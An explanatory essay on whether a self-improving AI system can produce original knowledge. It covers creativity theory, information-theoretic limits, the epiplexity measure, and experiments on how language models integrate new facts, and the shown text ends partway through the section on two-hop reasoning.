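# Can a Self-Improving AI Generate Original Knowledge?

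## What would count as original knowledge from a machine?

A self-improving AI system uses its output to change its own weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), code, tools or stored knowledge so that later versions perform better. Researchers disagree about whether such a system can generate original knowledge or only rearrange what people have put into it. This disagreement is older than the electronic computer, and it is hard to settle partly because producing new knowledge is much harder than producing something new.

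A 30-digit number that a computer picks at random is almost certainly one that nobody has ever written. If eight billion people had each written down a different one every second since the Big Bang, they would have covered less than one percent of them. Such a number is new, but nobody wants it, whereas a proof of a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to settle for decades is new and correct, and people wanted it before it existed.

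Original knowledge is a claim, proof, method or concept that is new to everyone, correct, and worth having. Specialists judge whether something is new by comparing it with the published record, and their verdict is provisional because someone may later find a forgotten paper. Patent examiners make a formal version of this judgment, since a patent requires that the invention not be obvious to a skilled person. Margaret Boden's *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) mentions an AI program of the early 1980s whose design for a three-dimensional silicon chip earned a patent. Tests of correctness are firmer. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, and an experiment can refute a chemical prediction, though it costs more and takes longer.

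Worth is the hardest part to judge objectively. Boden, a cognitive scientist who wrote about machine creativity for decades, holds that calling an idea creative always involves a social judgment, and societies sometimes judge badly. Ignaz Semmelweis told doctors that washing their hands would prevent childbed fever. He was right, and his advice could save many lives, but his colleagues reviled him for it.

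### New to whom, and new in what way

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden defines a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. She distinguishes personal novelty, where the idea is new to whoever came up with it, from historical novelty, where, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison first, but the girl has still done something imaginative, unless an adult had been introducing the key ideas into the conversation.

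That proviso matters a lot for language models, because their training text contains *Macbeth* and much of what critics have written about it. People have to know what was in that text before they credit a model with even personal novelty.

An older family of programs shows the gap between the two more cleanly. From the mid-1970s Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues built BACON, which took experimental data from the notebooks of long-dead scientists and looked for laws in them. It found Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law. As Boden says, this was nearly all personal novelty: the laws were new to the program and old news to physics. (A few results were historically new, among them a more general version of Black's law, which concerns heat.)

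Boden also distinguishes three ways of arriving at a new idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in a new way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity searches a space whose rules stay fixed. BACON worked this way. Its developers programmed it to look for mathematical relationships, simplest first, so it tried constants and straight lines before ratios and products. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were open strings of carbon atoms. August Kekulé dropped that assumption and proposed that benzene was a ring, which made a new branch of chemistry possible.

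Boden concedes that the line between exploring and transforming is blurry, because even a small rule change permits something the old rules forbade. Some theorists treat transformation as exploration of the possible rules themselves. Critics of BACON still thought the line mattered. In their view, the great step was to ask whether mathematics describes physical events at all, and the programmers had already given BACON that question.

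A machine that explored or combined ideas well enough could still produce plenty of original knowledge, even if it never changed a rule the way Kekulé did. Boden points out that even Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring.

The hard part is combining ideas well. A computer can pair stored ideas indefinitely, but nearly all of the pairs will be worthless. According to Boden, programs in 2009 lacked the rich store of associations that lets a person see which pairs have a point. Language models have since acquired much of that store. But Boden had also predicted, in the abstract of *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, that generating new ideas would be easier for AI than evaluating them. That prediction has held up better, since choosing the evaluator is still the main design problem for anyone building a self-improving system.

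### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The classic argument against machine originality comes from Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed and never finished. In Note G, reprinted in the notebook *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she warned against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do what people knew how to order it to do and follow a chain of analysis, but it could not anticipate a truth.

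People quote the rest of the passage less often. In the longer extract in Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine*, Lovelace adds that the engine would probably influence science indirectly. Mathematicians would have to rearrange and combine known formulas to prepare them for the machine, and this would throw many subjects "into new lights". So she thought that recombining known truths could teach people something, and she credited the people who did the recombining.

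Alan Turing (1950) replied to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He thought her view had been reasonable, since nothing she knew about the Engine would have encouraged her to think otherwise. He then considered two variants of her objection.

Alan Turing answered the charge that a machine can never do anything really new by saying that people may be no different. He argued that no one can be sure their own "original work" did not simply grow from a seed planted by a teacher, or from well-known general principles. His reply shows that if drawing on what others have supplied disqualifies a machine, it also disqualifies people, but it doesn't show that machines are original.

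In response to the charge that a machine can never take us by surprise, Turing said that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he had guessed hastily and carelessly at what they would do. This is weak evidence of originality, because surprise can come from the observer's ignorance, and Turing expected his critics to say that it reflected no credit on the machine. His explanation of why people make the charge is much better. He wrote that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that a mind that has a fact immediately has all its consequences too. This assumption is false, and anyone who forgets that will conclude that merely working out consequences has no value. For example, every theorem of number theory follows from a page of axioms, but someone still has to find the proofs.

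### The Lovelace Test

Half a century later, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) tried to turn Lovelace's objection into a test for machines in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. They wanted to replace Turing's test, which a machine passes if people who converse with it can't tell it from a human. They complained that Turing's test rewards trickery. Their test looks at the relation between a machine, its output and its designer.

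Selmer Bringsjord defines the test in *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment*. An artificial agent passes if it produces an output through processes it can repeat, not through a hardware fluke, and its designer cannot explain how it did so by appeal to its architecture, stored knowledge and core functions. The designer may freeze the system, inspect it, and take up to a year or two to explain the output. Someone else with the same knowledge and resources may take the designer's place.

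Bringsjord then imagines that mathematicians have struggled with a problem for decades. A researcher encodes it and gives it to OTTER, a theorem-proving program, which finds a proof. The newspapers call the machine brilliant, but it fails the Lovelace Test because its designer knows the encoding, the search algorithm and the rules of inference, and can explain exactly where the proof came from. The case is realistic, since an automated prover settled the Robbins problem, an old open question in algebra, in 1996. The test is odd because it puts a new, correct and valuable result in the same category as everything else a machine does on instruction.

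The verdict also depends on what the designer knows. Boden describes a team at the University of Sussex who used an evolutionary program (one that makes random changes to a design and keeps the fittest results) on real electronic circuits. They wanted an oscillator but, to their amazement, got a primitive radio receiver that picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. They later traced the effect to the aerial-like properties of printed circuit boards, the order in which they had set some switches, and a soldering iron that someone had left plugged in. Setting aside whether they could have repeated the run, the same circuit would have passed the test at first, when they could not explain it, and failed it later, when they could.

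*The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) reports the standard criticism of the original Lovelace Test, that no system can ever pass because anyone with the resources to build a system can, with enough time, explain it. Language models raise the opposite problem, that a system might pass too easily. Bringsjord told Vice that engineers "know exactly what to expect from their system", which is fair for a program written by hand. But the developers of a large language model wrote only the training procedure, which then set the weights, and they usually can't say why the model produced a particular limerick. The limerick therefore passes on a demanding reading of "explain", though OTTER's proof fails, but nothing passes if "it computed each word from these weights" counts as an explanation. The test gives no principled way to choose between these readings.

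Riedl's replacement drops the explanation criterion. An evaluator names a type of artefact and a growing list of constraints, such as a story with an alien abduction and a helpful talking cat, and the score is the number of challenges the machine meets before it fails one. The test is easy to run, but it only requires the level of an unskilled human, and nobody checks whether the story has been told before. For knowledge, it is better to judge the result directly for novelty, correctness and worth, and to consider separately how much the designers contributed.

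### How a language model learns

Most of the systems now in dispute are built around a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers start with random weights and feed in text from books, websites and code. After each prediction, they adjust the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. After trillions of tokens they have a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly. This stage doesn't reward truth or novelty as such, and a true sentence becomes more probable only because people tend to write it.

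The next stage is training by reward. The model produces several answers to the same question, which differ because a program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Each answer is scored, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from human raters, a second model that imitates them, or an automatic check, such as running the code that the model wrote. When the scores come from an automatic check, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

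Turing sketched the same idea in 1950 and had already tried it on a simple machine, without much success by his own account. He also noted that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed, roughly, the number of rewards and punishments given. So a single mark of right or wrong on a fifty-page proof conveys at most one bit.

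A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. A user who tells the model a new fact adds it only to the current conversation, and by default the next conversation starts without it. Self-improvement therefore requires more than being told new facts in a conversation.

### The parts of a self-improving system

Four parts are enough to describe most designs: a generator that proposes outputs, a verifier that tests them, a memory that stores the ones worth keeping, and an update that changes the system based on them. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, gives the 2022 method STaR as a simple example. A model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems, a program keeps the attempts that end in the correct answer, and developers train the model further on those attempts and repeat the process.

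Designers can swap each part. The verifier may be a list of principles, a majority vote among many samples, or the model itself. The update may leave the weights alone and change what surrounds them, a split that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) uses to sort the whole field: some systems alter the model, and others alter its prompts, memory or tools. The verifier matters most. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) surveys everything from models that revise their own drafts to systems that conduct AI research, and concludes that every category depends on a reliable signal of what counts as better. (Revising a draft is a borderline member, since it leaves the system as it was unless something stores the lesson.)

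The source of that signal decides whether the loop is closed. In a closed loop no new data and no checks come from outside: a model writes questions, answers them, grades its own answers and trains on the grades. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that when one model is both generator and judge, its biases may grow from round to round. STaR is not closed in this sense, because people supplied the problems and the correct answers. A system that runs laboratory experiments is still less closed, since each result can contain something that was nowhere in the training text. (Usage varies: Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, apply "closed-loop" to the full cycle of acquiring data, selecting it, training on it and refining answers.)

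People do much of the knowledge-building in practice, and they do it outside the model. *Can AI Build New Knowledge?*, the abstract of a panel at the 2026 computer vision conference ECCV, describes current progress as a loop in which humans inspect a model's failures, design new data and training methods, and retrain it.

One of two disputes in the research on these systems is whether combining known things can yield original knowledge. Lovelace thought the Analytical Engine could only help people use what they were "already acquainted with", and a modern version of her view is that a model trained on human text can't contain more than the text did. Turing replied that known facts can have consequences nobody has worked out, which suggests that combining them can yield original knowledge.

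The other dispute is whether the process can continue or will stall after a few results. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. Weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed framework and brings diminishing returns. Strong self-improvement also raises the capacity to improve, and the paper finds no deployed system that has convincingly reached it. Turing raised the same question by comparing minds to atomic piles. He wrote that an idea presented to most minds produces less than one idea in return on average, like a neutron that enters a pile below critical size and causes a disturbance that dies away. In a few minds, one idea leads to a second and a third until there is a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made "supercritical" in this way, and said that he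 had no very convincing arguments to offer.

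## Can computing on existing information create new information?

Turing had no convincing argument that a machine could become supercritical, and information theory seems to show that it can't. Two standard theorems imply that processing data can't add information to them, and a self-improving system in a closed loop only processes what it already has.

### Two theorems against novelty

Claude Shannon's theory measures information in bits, as a reduction in uncertainty. Someone who learns how a fair coin landed gains one bit. The mutual information I(X;W) is the average number of bits a person learns about W by looking at X.

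Let W be some part of the world, X the data that people have collected about it, and Y the result of any computation on X that takes no second look at W. The data processing inequality is the theorem that

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W).

Suppose W is the weather in a village in 1850 and X is a farmer's diary. Historians can index the diary, correct its dates and fit a statistical model to it, and may understand it far better as a result. But if the farmer was ill in March and wrote nothing, no analysis of the diary will tell them more about that month's rain than the other entries imply. Adding random steps to the analysis doesn't help either, because a coin tossed today has no connection with that rain.

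Let X be all the text in a model's training set. Everything the model writes is a Y, and so is everything its successors write after training on that output. Each step in this chain can lose information about the world but cannot add any. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) present this argument fairly and even strengthen it before arguing that it is the wrong way to think about learning. They point out that a program normally picks a model's "random" samples with a pseudorandom number generator, so the production of synthetic data is entirely deterministic.

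The data processing inequality concerns uncertain quantities, and a finished proof has no uncertainty in it. For single objects theorists use Kolmogorov complexity. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. A million zeros have a low K, and so do the first million digits of π, because a short program prints them. A million coin tosses nearly always have a K of about a million. There aren't enough short programs to go round, and fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a program even ten bits shorter than itself. (Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount.)

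The algorithmic counterpart of the data processing inequality is

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c.

Here x is the starting material, f is a procedure applied to x, f(x) is the result, K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, and c is a constant, the length of the code that joins two programs. If we run the shortest program for x and pass its output to the shortest program for f, we get f(x). The shortest program for f(x) therefore can't be longer than those two programs plus the code that joins them.

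### A billion versions for thirty bits

In 2008 Matt Mahoney, a programmer known for his work on data compression, applied this reasoning to programs that rewrite themselves. Yampolskiy (2015) reports Mahoney's definitions in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. A goal is a function that scores a program's output, and the score may rise if the program runs longer. Roughly, one program improves on another if it scores higher in the same running time. A self-improving program outputs an improved program, which outputs a further improved one, and so on without end.

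Call the first program P₁ and the nth Pₙ. Nobody has to store Pₙ in order to have it. It is enough to keep P₁, the number n, and a few lines of code that run P₁, take the program it outputs, run that one, and stop when the count reaches n. This recipe is itself a program that outputs Pₙ, so

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + K(n) + c.

A whole number n takes about log₂ n bits to write in binary, plus a much smaller amount to mark where the number ends. The complexity of the nth version is therefore at most about log₂ n bits greater than the first version's.

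Two to the thirtieth power is slightly more than a billion, so any version number up to a billion fits in 30 bits. Marking the end of the number takes around ten more, and the loop takes a fixed number of bits regardless of the version. A billion rounds of self-improvement therefore add about 30 bits plus these lower-order terms, which is less than the word "theorem" takes up in a text file. Yampolskiy takes the result to imply that only "a very limited amount of knowledge gain" is possible in practice.

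The derivation requires each version to follow from the one before, with no outside input. Mahoney built this condition into his concept. *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes in full a message in which Mahoney wrote that self-improvement in his sense "does not make use of external information not available at the start". He therefore excluded machine learning, human education and evolution. His bound applies to the strictest kind of closed loop. A system that runs experiments takes in new data every round, and its complexity can grow as fast as the data arrive.

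### The scandal of deduction

The same puzzle arises in the philosophy of logic. In 1934 Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel argued, perhaps tongue in cheek, that an inference can't be both valid and useful, because it is valid only if the premises already contain the conclusion, and then the conclusion isn't new.

Sagüillo (2014), in *Hintikka on Information and Deduction*, compares this with a riddle that the logician Jaakko Hintikka called a scandal of deduction. On the usual account, the information in a sentence consists of the possibilities it excludes. "It rained on Tuesday" excludes every possible world with a dry Tuesday. A valid conclusion excludes only possibilities that the premises already exclude, so anyone who has the premises gains no information from the conclusion. Hintikka imagined a clever freshman hearing this and asking what the point of logic and mathematics is. Hintikka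 thought the question should embarrass the teachers, since nobody had defined a sense in which deduction gives new information.

Hintikka tried to supply one himself in *Surface Information and Depth Information* (1970). His *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics* gives a compact version. It isn't always obvious which possibilities a sentence excludes. Some seem open until a chain of inferences rules them out. Surface information counts these as open, while depth information excludes them from the start. Deduction can therefore increase surface information without changing depth information.

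The printed clues in a sudoku exclude every grid except one, so they already contain the solution implicitly. But thousands of grids still look possible at first, and the solver has to rule them out.

Sequoiah-Grayson (2008), in *The Scandal of Deduction*, agrees that Hintikka found a real gap but argues that his measure doesn't fill it, chiefly because it covers only a restricted set of deductions. For deductions in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", his measure gives a gain of zero, even though that logic is enough to solve a sudoku. Sagüillo instead separates what follows from the premises, which is objective, from what a person knows to follow, which usually takes considerable effort to find out. This is surely right, as Turing had already seen, but it doesn't measure how much the effort achieved.

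### What a time limit changes

Both theorems, and the puzzle about deduction, describe an observer who has unlimited time to compute. Such an observer learns nothing from a proof, but anyone with limited time can learn something from it.

A theorem may fit on one line even though its shortest proof fills a thousand pages. A short program can recover the proof from the statement by going through all possible texts in order of length, checking each one mechanically, and printing the first valid proof of the theorem. So the Kolmogorov complexity of the proof exceeds that of the statement by at most a constant. But Kolmogorov complexity doesn't include running time, which is nearly all of the difficulty in mathematics, and this program would take far too long to finish in practice.

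Mahoney's bound has the same weakness. His own definitions allow an infinite sequence of programs in which each one scores higher than the last in the same time, while their complexity hardly rises, which suggests that a program can improve a great deal without becoming much more complex. Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. He argues that if a program can rewrite itself into one that solves a problem, the rewriting counts as part of the solution, so the original could already solve the problem. This is true if the program has unlimited time, but someone who needs the answer this week is better off with the rewritten program.

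Higher complexity also doesn't mean that anything has improved. Peter de Blanc showed this in a message that McCabe quotes in *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008). His example is a machine that builds exact copies of itself, except that each copy's model number is one higher than its parent's. The series contains infinitely many different machines, but only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first. Eventually, then, a machine must build one more complex than itself, though only the model number has changed. (This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its constant c allows small increases.) McCabe accepts the argument but thinks it misses the point, since K isn't what anyone cares about. A billion PCs have about the same Kolmogorov complexity as one PC but can do vastly more. The notebook *Algorithmic Information Theory* similarly objects to K as a measure of useful complexity,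 because K is highest for totally random things.

So a measure of what a learner gains from data should limit the observer's computing time and separate structure from noise, neither of which K does.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues proposed such a measure in January 2026 and called it epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. The definition starts from a two-part message that conveys a data set X in as few bits as possible. The first part is a program P, |P| bits long, that assigns a probability to every possible data set. The second part uses those probabilities to encode X in log₂ 1/P(X) bits, so it is short when P gives X a high probability. A longer program is worth sending only if it saves more bits in the second part than it adds to the first.

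The new element is a limit T on running time. Among all programs that finish within T, let P* be the one that makes the expected total smallest. Then

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)],

where E stands for the average over X. S_T is the epiplexity, the number of bits of structure that pay for themselves at this level of computing power. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, which is everything that still looks random.

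A long run of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because the best program is the tiny one that treats all sequences as equally likely, and all the cost falls on the second part. The pattern 010101… has little of either. English text and computer code have a lot of epiplexity, since a large model of grammar, facts and conventions earns back its length. (Theorists had an earlier measure of structure, called sophistication, with no time limit. Because of a theorem by Gregory Chaitin, nobody can prove that any particular string has a sophistication above a fixed bound, which is often no more than a few thousand bits. That makes it awkward to use on a model with terabytes of weights.)

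With a time limit in place, computation can create information, and Finzi and colleagues prove it for the random kind. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program G that stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits. No program that runs in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, can tell the output from real coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage ε. The Shannon entropy of the output is still k. For an observer limited to polynomial time, however, the theorem gives

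n − 2 − nε < H(G(seed)) ≤ n + c.

If a 256-bit seed produces a million-bit output, the output contains 256 bits of information by Shannon's measure and nearly a million by the time-bounded one. A second theorem shows that the time-bounded measure is higher for the output than for the seed by more than n − k − nε − c. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but cryptographers believe they do and rely on them daily.

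This refutes the general rule that deterministic processing can't create information for a limited observer. But it doesn't show that such processing can create original knowledge, because all the created bits are noise. The epiplexity of the output is at most c + nε, which is negligible.

The proofs about structure are much weaker. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which they call "a very modest amount". They also think a short program can probably generate data with far more structure than the program itself contains, with no fixed limit on the excess. This is a conjecture supported by experiments.

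### Three rules of eight bits each

The clearest experiment uses elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells that are either on or off. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new state based only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be in eight combinations, and the rule assigns on or off to each combination, so there are 256 possible rules.

Finzi and colleagues filled rows of 64 cells at random and applied a rule to each row 48 times. They then trained language models on data sets of 100 million tokens to predict the final row from the first. They did this for rules 15, 30 and 54. The three tasks have practically the same Kolmogorov complexity, because the starting rows, eight bits for the rule and an instruction to repeat it 48 times determine the rest of the data.

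The models' loss curves looked nothing alike. Loss is the average number of bits a model needs to encode the next token, so it falls as the model learns to predict. The area between the curve and its final level is the simplest estimate of epiplexity. A large area means that the model kept learning structure for a long time.

| Rule | What the automaton does | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
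|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Settles into a periodic pattern | Falls fast, then stays flat | Low | Low |
| 30 | Looks chaotic | Makes no progress | Maximal | None |
| 54 | Produces complex, partly predictable patterns | Keeps falling slowly with more compute | Medium | High |

Rule 54 produces gliders, small shapes that travel along the row and collide in regular ways. The rule's eight bits don't explicitly describe gliders. A model without enough compute to work through all 48 steps has to learn facts about gliders to make good predictions, and its extra bits of program hold those facts.

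The ranking of data sets is more reliable than the absolute numbers. The estimate from the area under the loss curve rests on a heuristic argument. A more rigorous method trains a second model on samples from the first and counts the bits needed to keep the two in step. It takes two to ten times as long and usually gives estimates several times smaller, but the methods mostly agree on which data sets contain more structure.

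### A strategy that was not in the data's source

Predicting a text can take skills that writing it didn't. Finzi and colleagues make this point in reply to people who often argue that a model trained to predict human text can at best reproduce the process that wrote it. They use an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A model that can predict the murderer's name on the last page of a detective novel must have worked out who did it, whereas the novelist didn't have to, since she may have picked the murderer first and planted the clues afterwards.

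The researchers tested this with Markov chains, random sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each chain had eight symbols and its own table of probabilities for which symbol follows which. The generating program used the table to draw a sequence of 512 symbols. The model then saw the table, with the entries for some symbols deleted, followed by the sequence.

Where the table was intact, a model could look up the probabilities, as the generating program did. For a symbol with missing entries, it had to count what had followed that symbol so far in the sequence and estimate the probabilities from those counts. The models learned the lookup first and the estimation later. Their final loss matched the theoretical value for a predictor that does both. Measured epiplexity was also higher when only part of the table was missing than when all or none of it was, as expected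 if the models had to learn two methods instead of one.

The program that generated the data had the full table, so it contained no estimation. The models therefore learned a working method that the program did not have, which contradicts the idea that prediction can only copy its source.

In a harder variant, the researchers ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid some of the starting cells. The computing needed before the loss settled grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the model tried every possible set of values for those cells and discarded the ones that didn't fit. So even when computation can uncover a hidden cause in principle, it can take too much computing to be practical if there's no shortcut.

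In Boden's terms, all of this is personal novelty. Statisticians have estimated probabilities from counts for centuries, and people who study cellular automata knew about gliders long before these experiments. The experiments refute the argument that a system can never produce more than was put into it, but none of them produced anything that nobody already knew.

### Structure is not knowledge

Epiplexity measures the amount of structure "irrespective of its content", as Finzi and colleagues put it, so a high value is not necessarily a sign of knowledge. Suppose an astrological school used its elaborate rules to compute a million horoscopes from planetary positions. A model trained on them would have a great deal to learn, including some real astronomy. The horoscopes' epiplexity would therefore be high, but their predictions about people's love lives would still be worthless.

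There is some evidence that structure learned from one dataset can be useful beyond it. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first gave higher epiplexity and made prediction harder, because the model had to infer how the game reached that position. The researchers then trained both models on two new tasks. The position-first model did about as well as the other on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side had the advantage. These results are encouraging but limited evidence, and the researchers note that more structure doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task.

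Epiplexity also depends on the observer's computing power. In a further experiment with rule 54, it rose with computing power at first, as models learned more about the gliders. Past a certain point it dropped abruptly, because there was enough computing power to run a model that worked through the steps one at a time. That model needed only the simple rule, not a catalogue of gliders. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be rare for natural data, because nobody has enough computing power to simulate the physics from first principles. It is still odd to call information new if it disappears when the observer has a bigger computer, though mathematical knowledge behaves the same way. Tables of logarithms, for example, were very useful in 1650 but are rarely needed now that computers can calculate the values directly.

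*Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, suggests that how much a model can learn from simulated data also depends on whether it has the simulator's code. A risk model can learn a lot from a simulator of financial crises when it has only the simulated prices, because it has to discover their regularities. If it also has the code, the epiplexity of those prices can fall sharply. A self-improving system often has the code, because it wrote the program that generates its training data. It can teach itself little this way if running the code takes little compute, but there is still plenty to learn if running it takes a lot, as many steps of rule 54 do for a small model. Likewise, the rules of chess fit on a page, but AlphaZero learned to play at a superhuman level from those rules and games against itself.

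A system cannot yet use epiplexity directly as a guide for collecting structure as fast as possible. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) observes that training a network requires a signal for each batch that takes little compute to produce, and that neither method of estimating epiplexity naturally yields one. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proposes more tractable estimators for choosing and generating training data. Even a perfect estimator would need a verifier, because false text that has structure, such as the horoscopes, would also score well.

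### Facts that computation cannot reach

The reply from limited computation leaves the data processing inequality standing. It remains a theorem, and for facts that depend on observing the world it has real force. If a coin lies under a cup, no reasoner can deduce which way up it is, and a million generations of ever cleverer reasoners will do no better. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) keeps the two matters apart by defining two quantities. One is the mutual information between an agent's internal state and a variable that describes its environment. The other is the compute-bounded structure that Finzi and colleagues measure. A closed loop can raise the second for a long time and can never raise the first above what its original data allowed. (*On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and argues that fully closed loops degenerate,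 whereas loops with an outside anchor behave differently.)

How much this matters depends on the field. In pure mathematics, no missing fact has to be observed, since the axioms settle every provable statement, and progress is limited only by computing time and good ideas. In chemistry, medicine or history, a system that reasons about existing data can find consequences that everyone had missed. It may keep finding them for years, because people have analysed only a fraction of what they've recorded. It will also produce hypotheses that the data can't decide between.

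In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of an unknown planet. Astronomers in Berlin then found Neptune within one degree of that position. Existing observations and Newton's laws already contained all the information about the sky in his calculation, but nobody had known where to look. He later used the same reasoning to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, proposing a planet close to the sun that he called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades for this planet, which doesn't exist.

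## How well do language models combine a new fact with what they already know?

Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune is an example of knowledge integration, which means combining a new fact with stored ones and using what follows from them together. A self-improving system that can't do this will accumulate facts without deriving anything further from them.

Suppose chemists make a new compound, veltrine, and find that it melts at 41 °C. (The compound and the number are both invented.) A system that has integrated this fact well should be able to:

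- name veltrine when someone asks which new compound melts at 41 °C
- work out that it also freezes at 41 °C, which is 105.8 °F
- join the fact to an old one: body temperature is about 37 °C, so a lump of veltrine stays solid in the hand
- join it to another new one: if Ashdown ointment is mostly veltrine, a tube of it will turn runny in a hot car
- revise whatever depended on an earlier value: if a handbook used to give 35 °C, the warning that veltrine melts in the hand has to go, but its colour and every other compound's melting point stay as they were
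- infer the number from scattered notes, such as "still solid at 40" and "liquid at 42", when no document states it

Developers can put the fact in the prompt, in an external store that the model searches, or in the weights. The choice strongly affects which of these consequences the model can draw.

### Prompts and stores

A fact in the prompt is the easiest to use, because the model processes it together with the question. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Reversal Curse* that models that read "A is B" in a prompt easily conclude that B is A. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) gave Llama 3 8B a prompt with eleven pairs of linked facts in random order. The model could sometimes combine the right two facts without writing out any reasoning.

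Models do less well when the prompt only implies the fact. *CL-bench Life* (2026), which tests models on messy everyday material such as fragmented notes and activity logs, reports that frontier models often rely on surface cues and miss the underlying relationships. Even when a model picks up a structure from its prompt, it may be unable to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) calls such structures "largely inert" in later tasks. Frontier models that reason in writing before they answer did better, many of them markedly, but still didn't completely solve the task. So a model will probably do well with the sentence "veltrine melts at 41 °C" and less well with twenty pages of lab notes that only imply the same fact.

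An external store keeps the fact from one conversation to the next. A program searches the store and copies what it finds into the prompt, where the model can use it like any other text in the prompt. The search is the weak point, because a fact it misses has no effect on the answer. If someone asks whether Ashdown ointment will survive a July afternoon in a delivery van, the system has to look up the ointment's ingredients and then veltrine's melting point, though the question mentions neither.

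### One direction only

A model doesn't have to search for facts stored in its weights. In principle, those facts could inform everything it writes, as a chemist's knowledge informs what the chemist writes. The usual way to add facts to the weights is fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a small set of texts), but it works much less well than one would hope.

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, for example that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. They worded each fact in 30 ways but always in the same order. When the training sentences gave the description before the name, the largest model was right 96.7% of the time if asked for the name, but 0.1% of the time if given the name and asked for the description. When the training sentences gave the name first, accuracy was 50% in the trained order and 0% in reverse, and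 in reverse the model rated the correct name no more probable than a random one. More data, other model sizes and training examples that stated other facts in both orders made no difference.

They called this the reversal curse. It seems to affect ordinary training too. GPT-4 could name a parent of a famous person 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the famous child only 33% of the time. (This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in the training text, and GPT-4 may have held back information about private individuals.)

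Later work has had more success explaining the reversal curse than removing it. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that a version of the curse occurs in a simplified model. There, the link from veltrine to 41 °C and the link from 41 °C to veltrine are stored in different blocks of one weight matrix. Training on the forward sentence updates the first block but leaves the second at zero, so when the model is given 41 °C, it scores every wrong compound as high as veltrine.

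Some newer training methods improve reverse recall by hiding words anywhere in a sentence and making the model restore them. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that these methods work only if the training makes the model predict the name itself. Their measurements suggest that the model then stores two separate entries, one for each direction, instead of a single fact it can recall in both. In effect, the training teaches the model the reversed fact as well, so the model doesn't have to work it out.

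### Joining two stored facts

To reach the answer, 41 °C, a model has to retrieve the ingredient in Ashdown ointment and then use it to retrieve the melting point. Researchers call such a question two-hop and the ingredient the bridge.

Balesni and colleagues tested whether language models can combine newly learned facts, using 693 invented chains of the form "Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing". They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on the separate facts. For 450 of the chains, they also supplied answers to questions that require both facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born, so that the models could learn to combine them. On the other 243, the models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the combined questions when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer without doing so, they did no better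 than chance.

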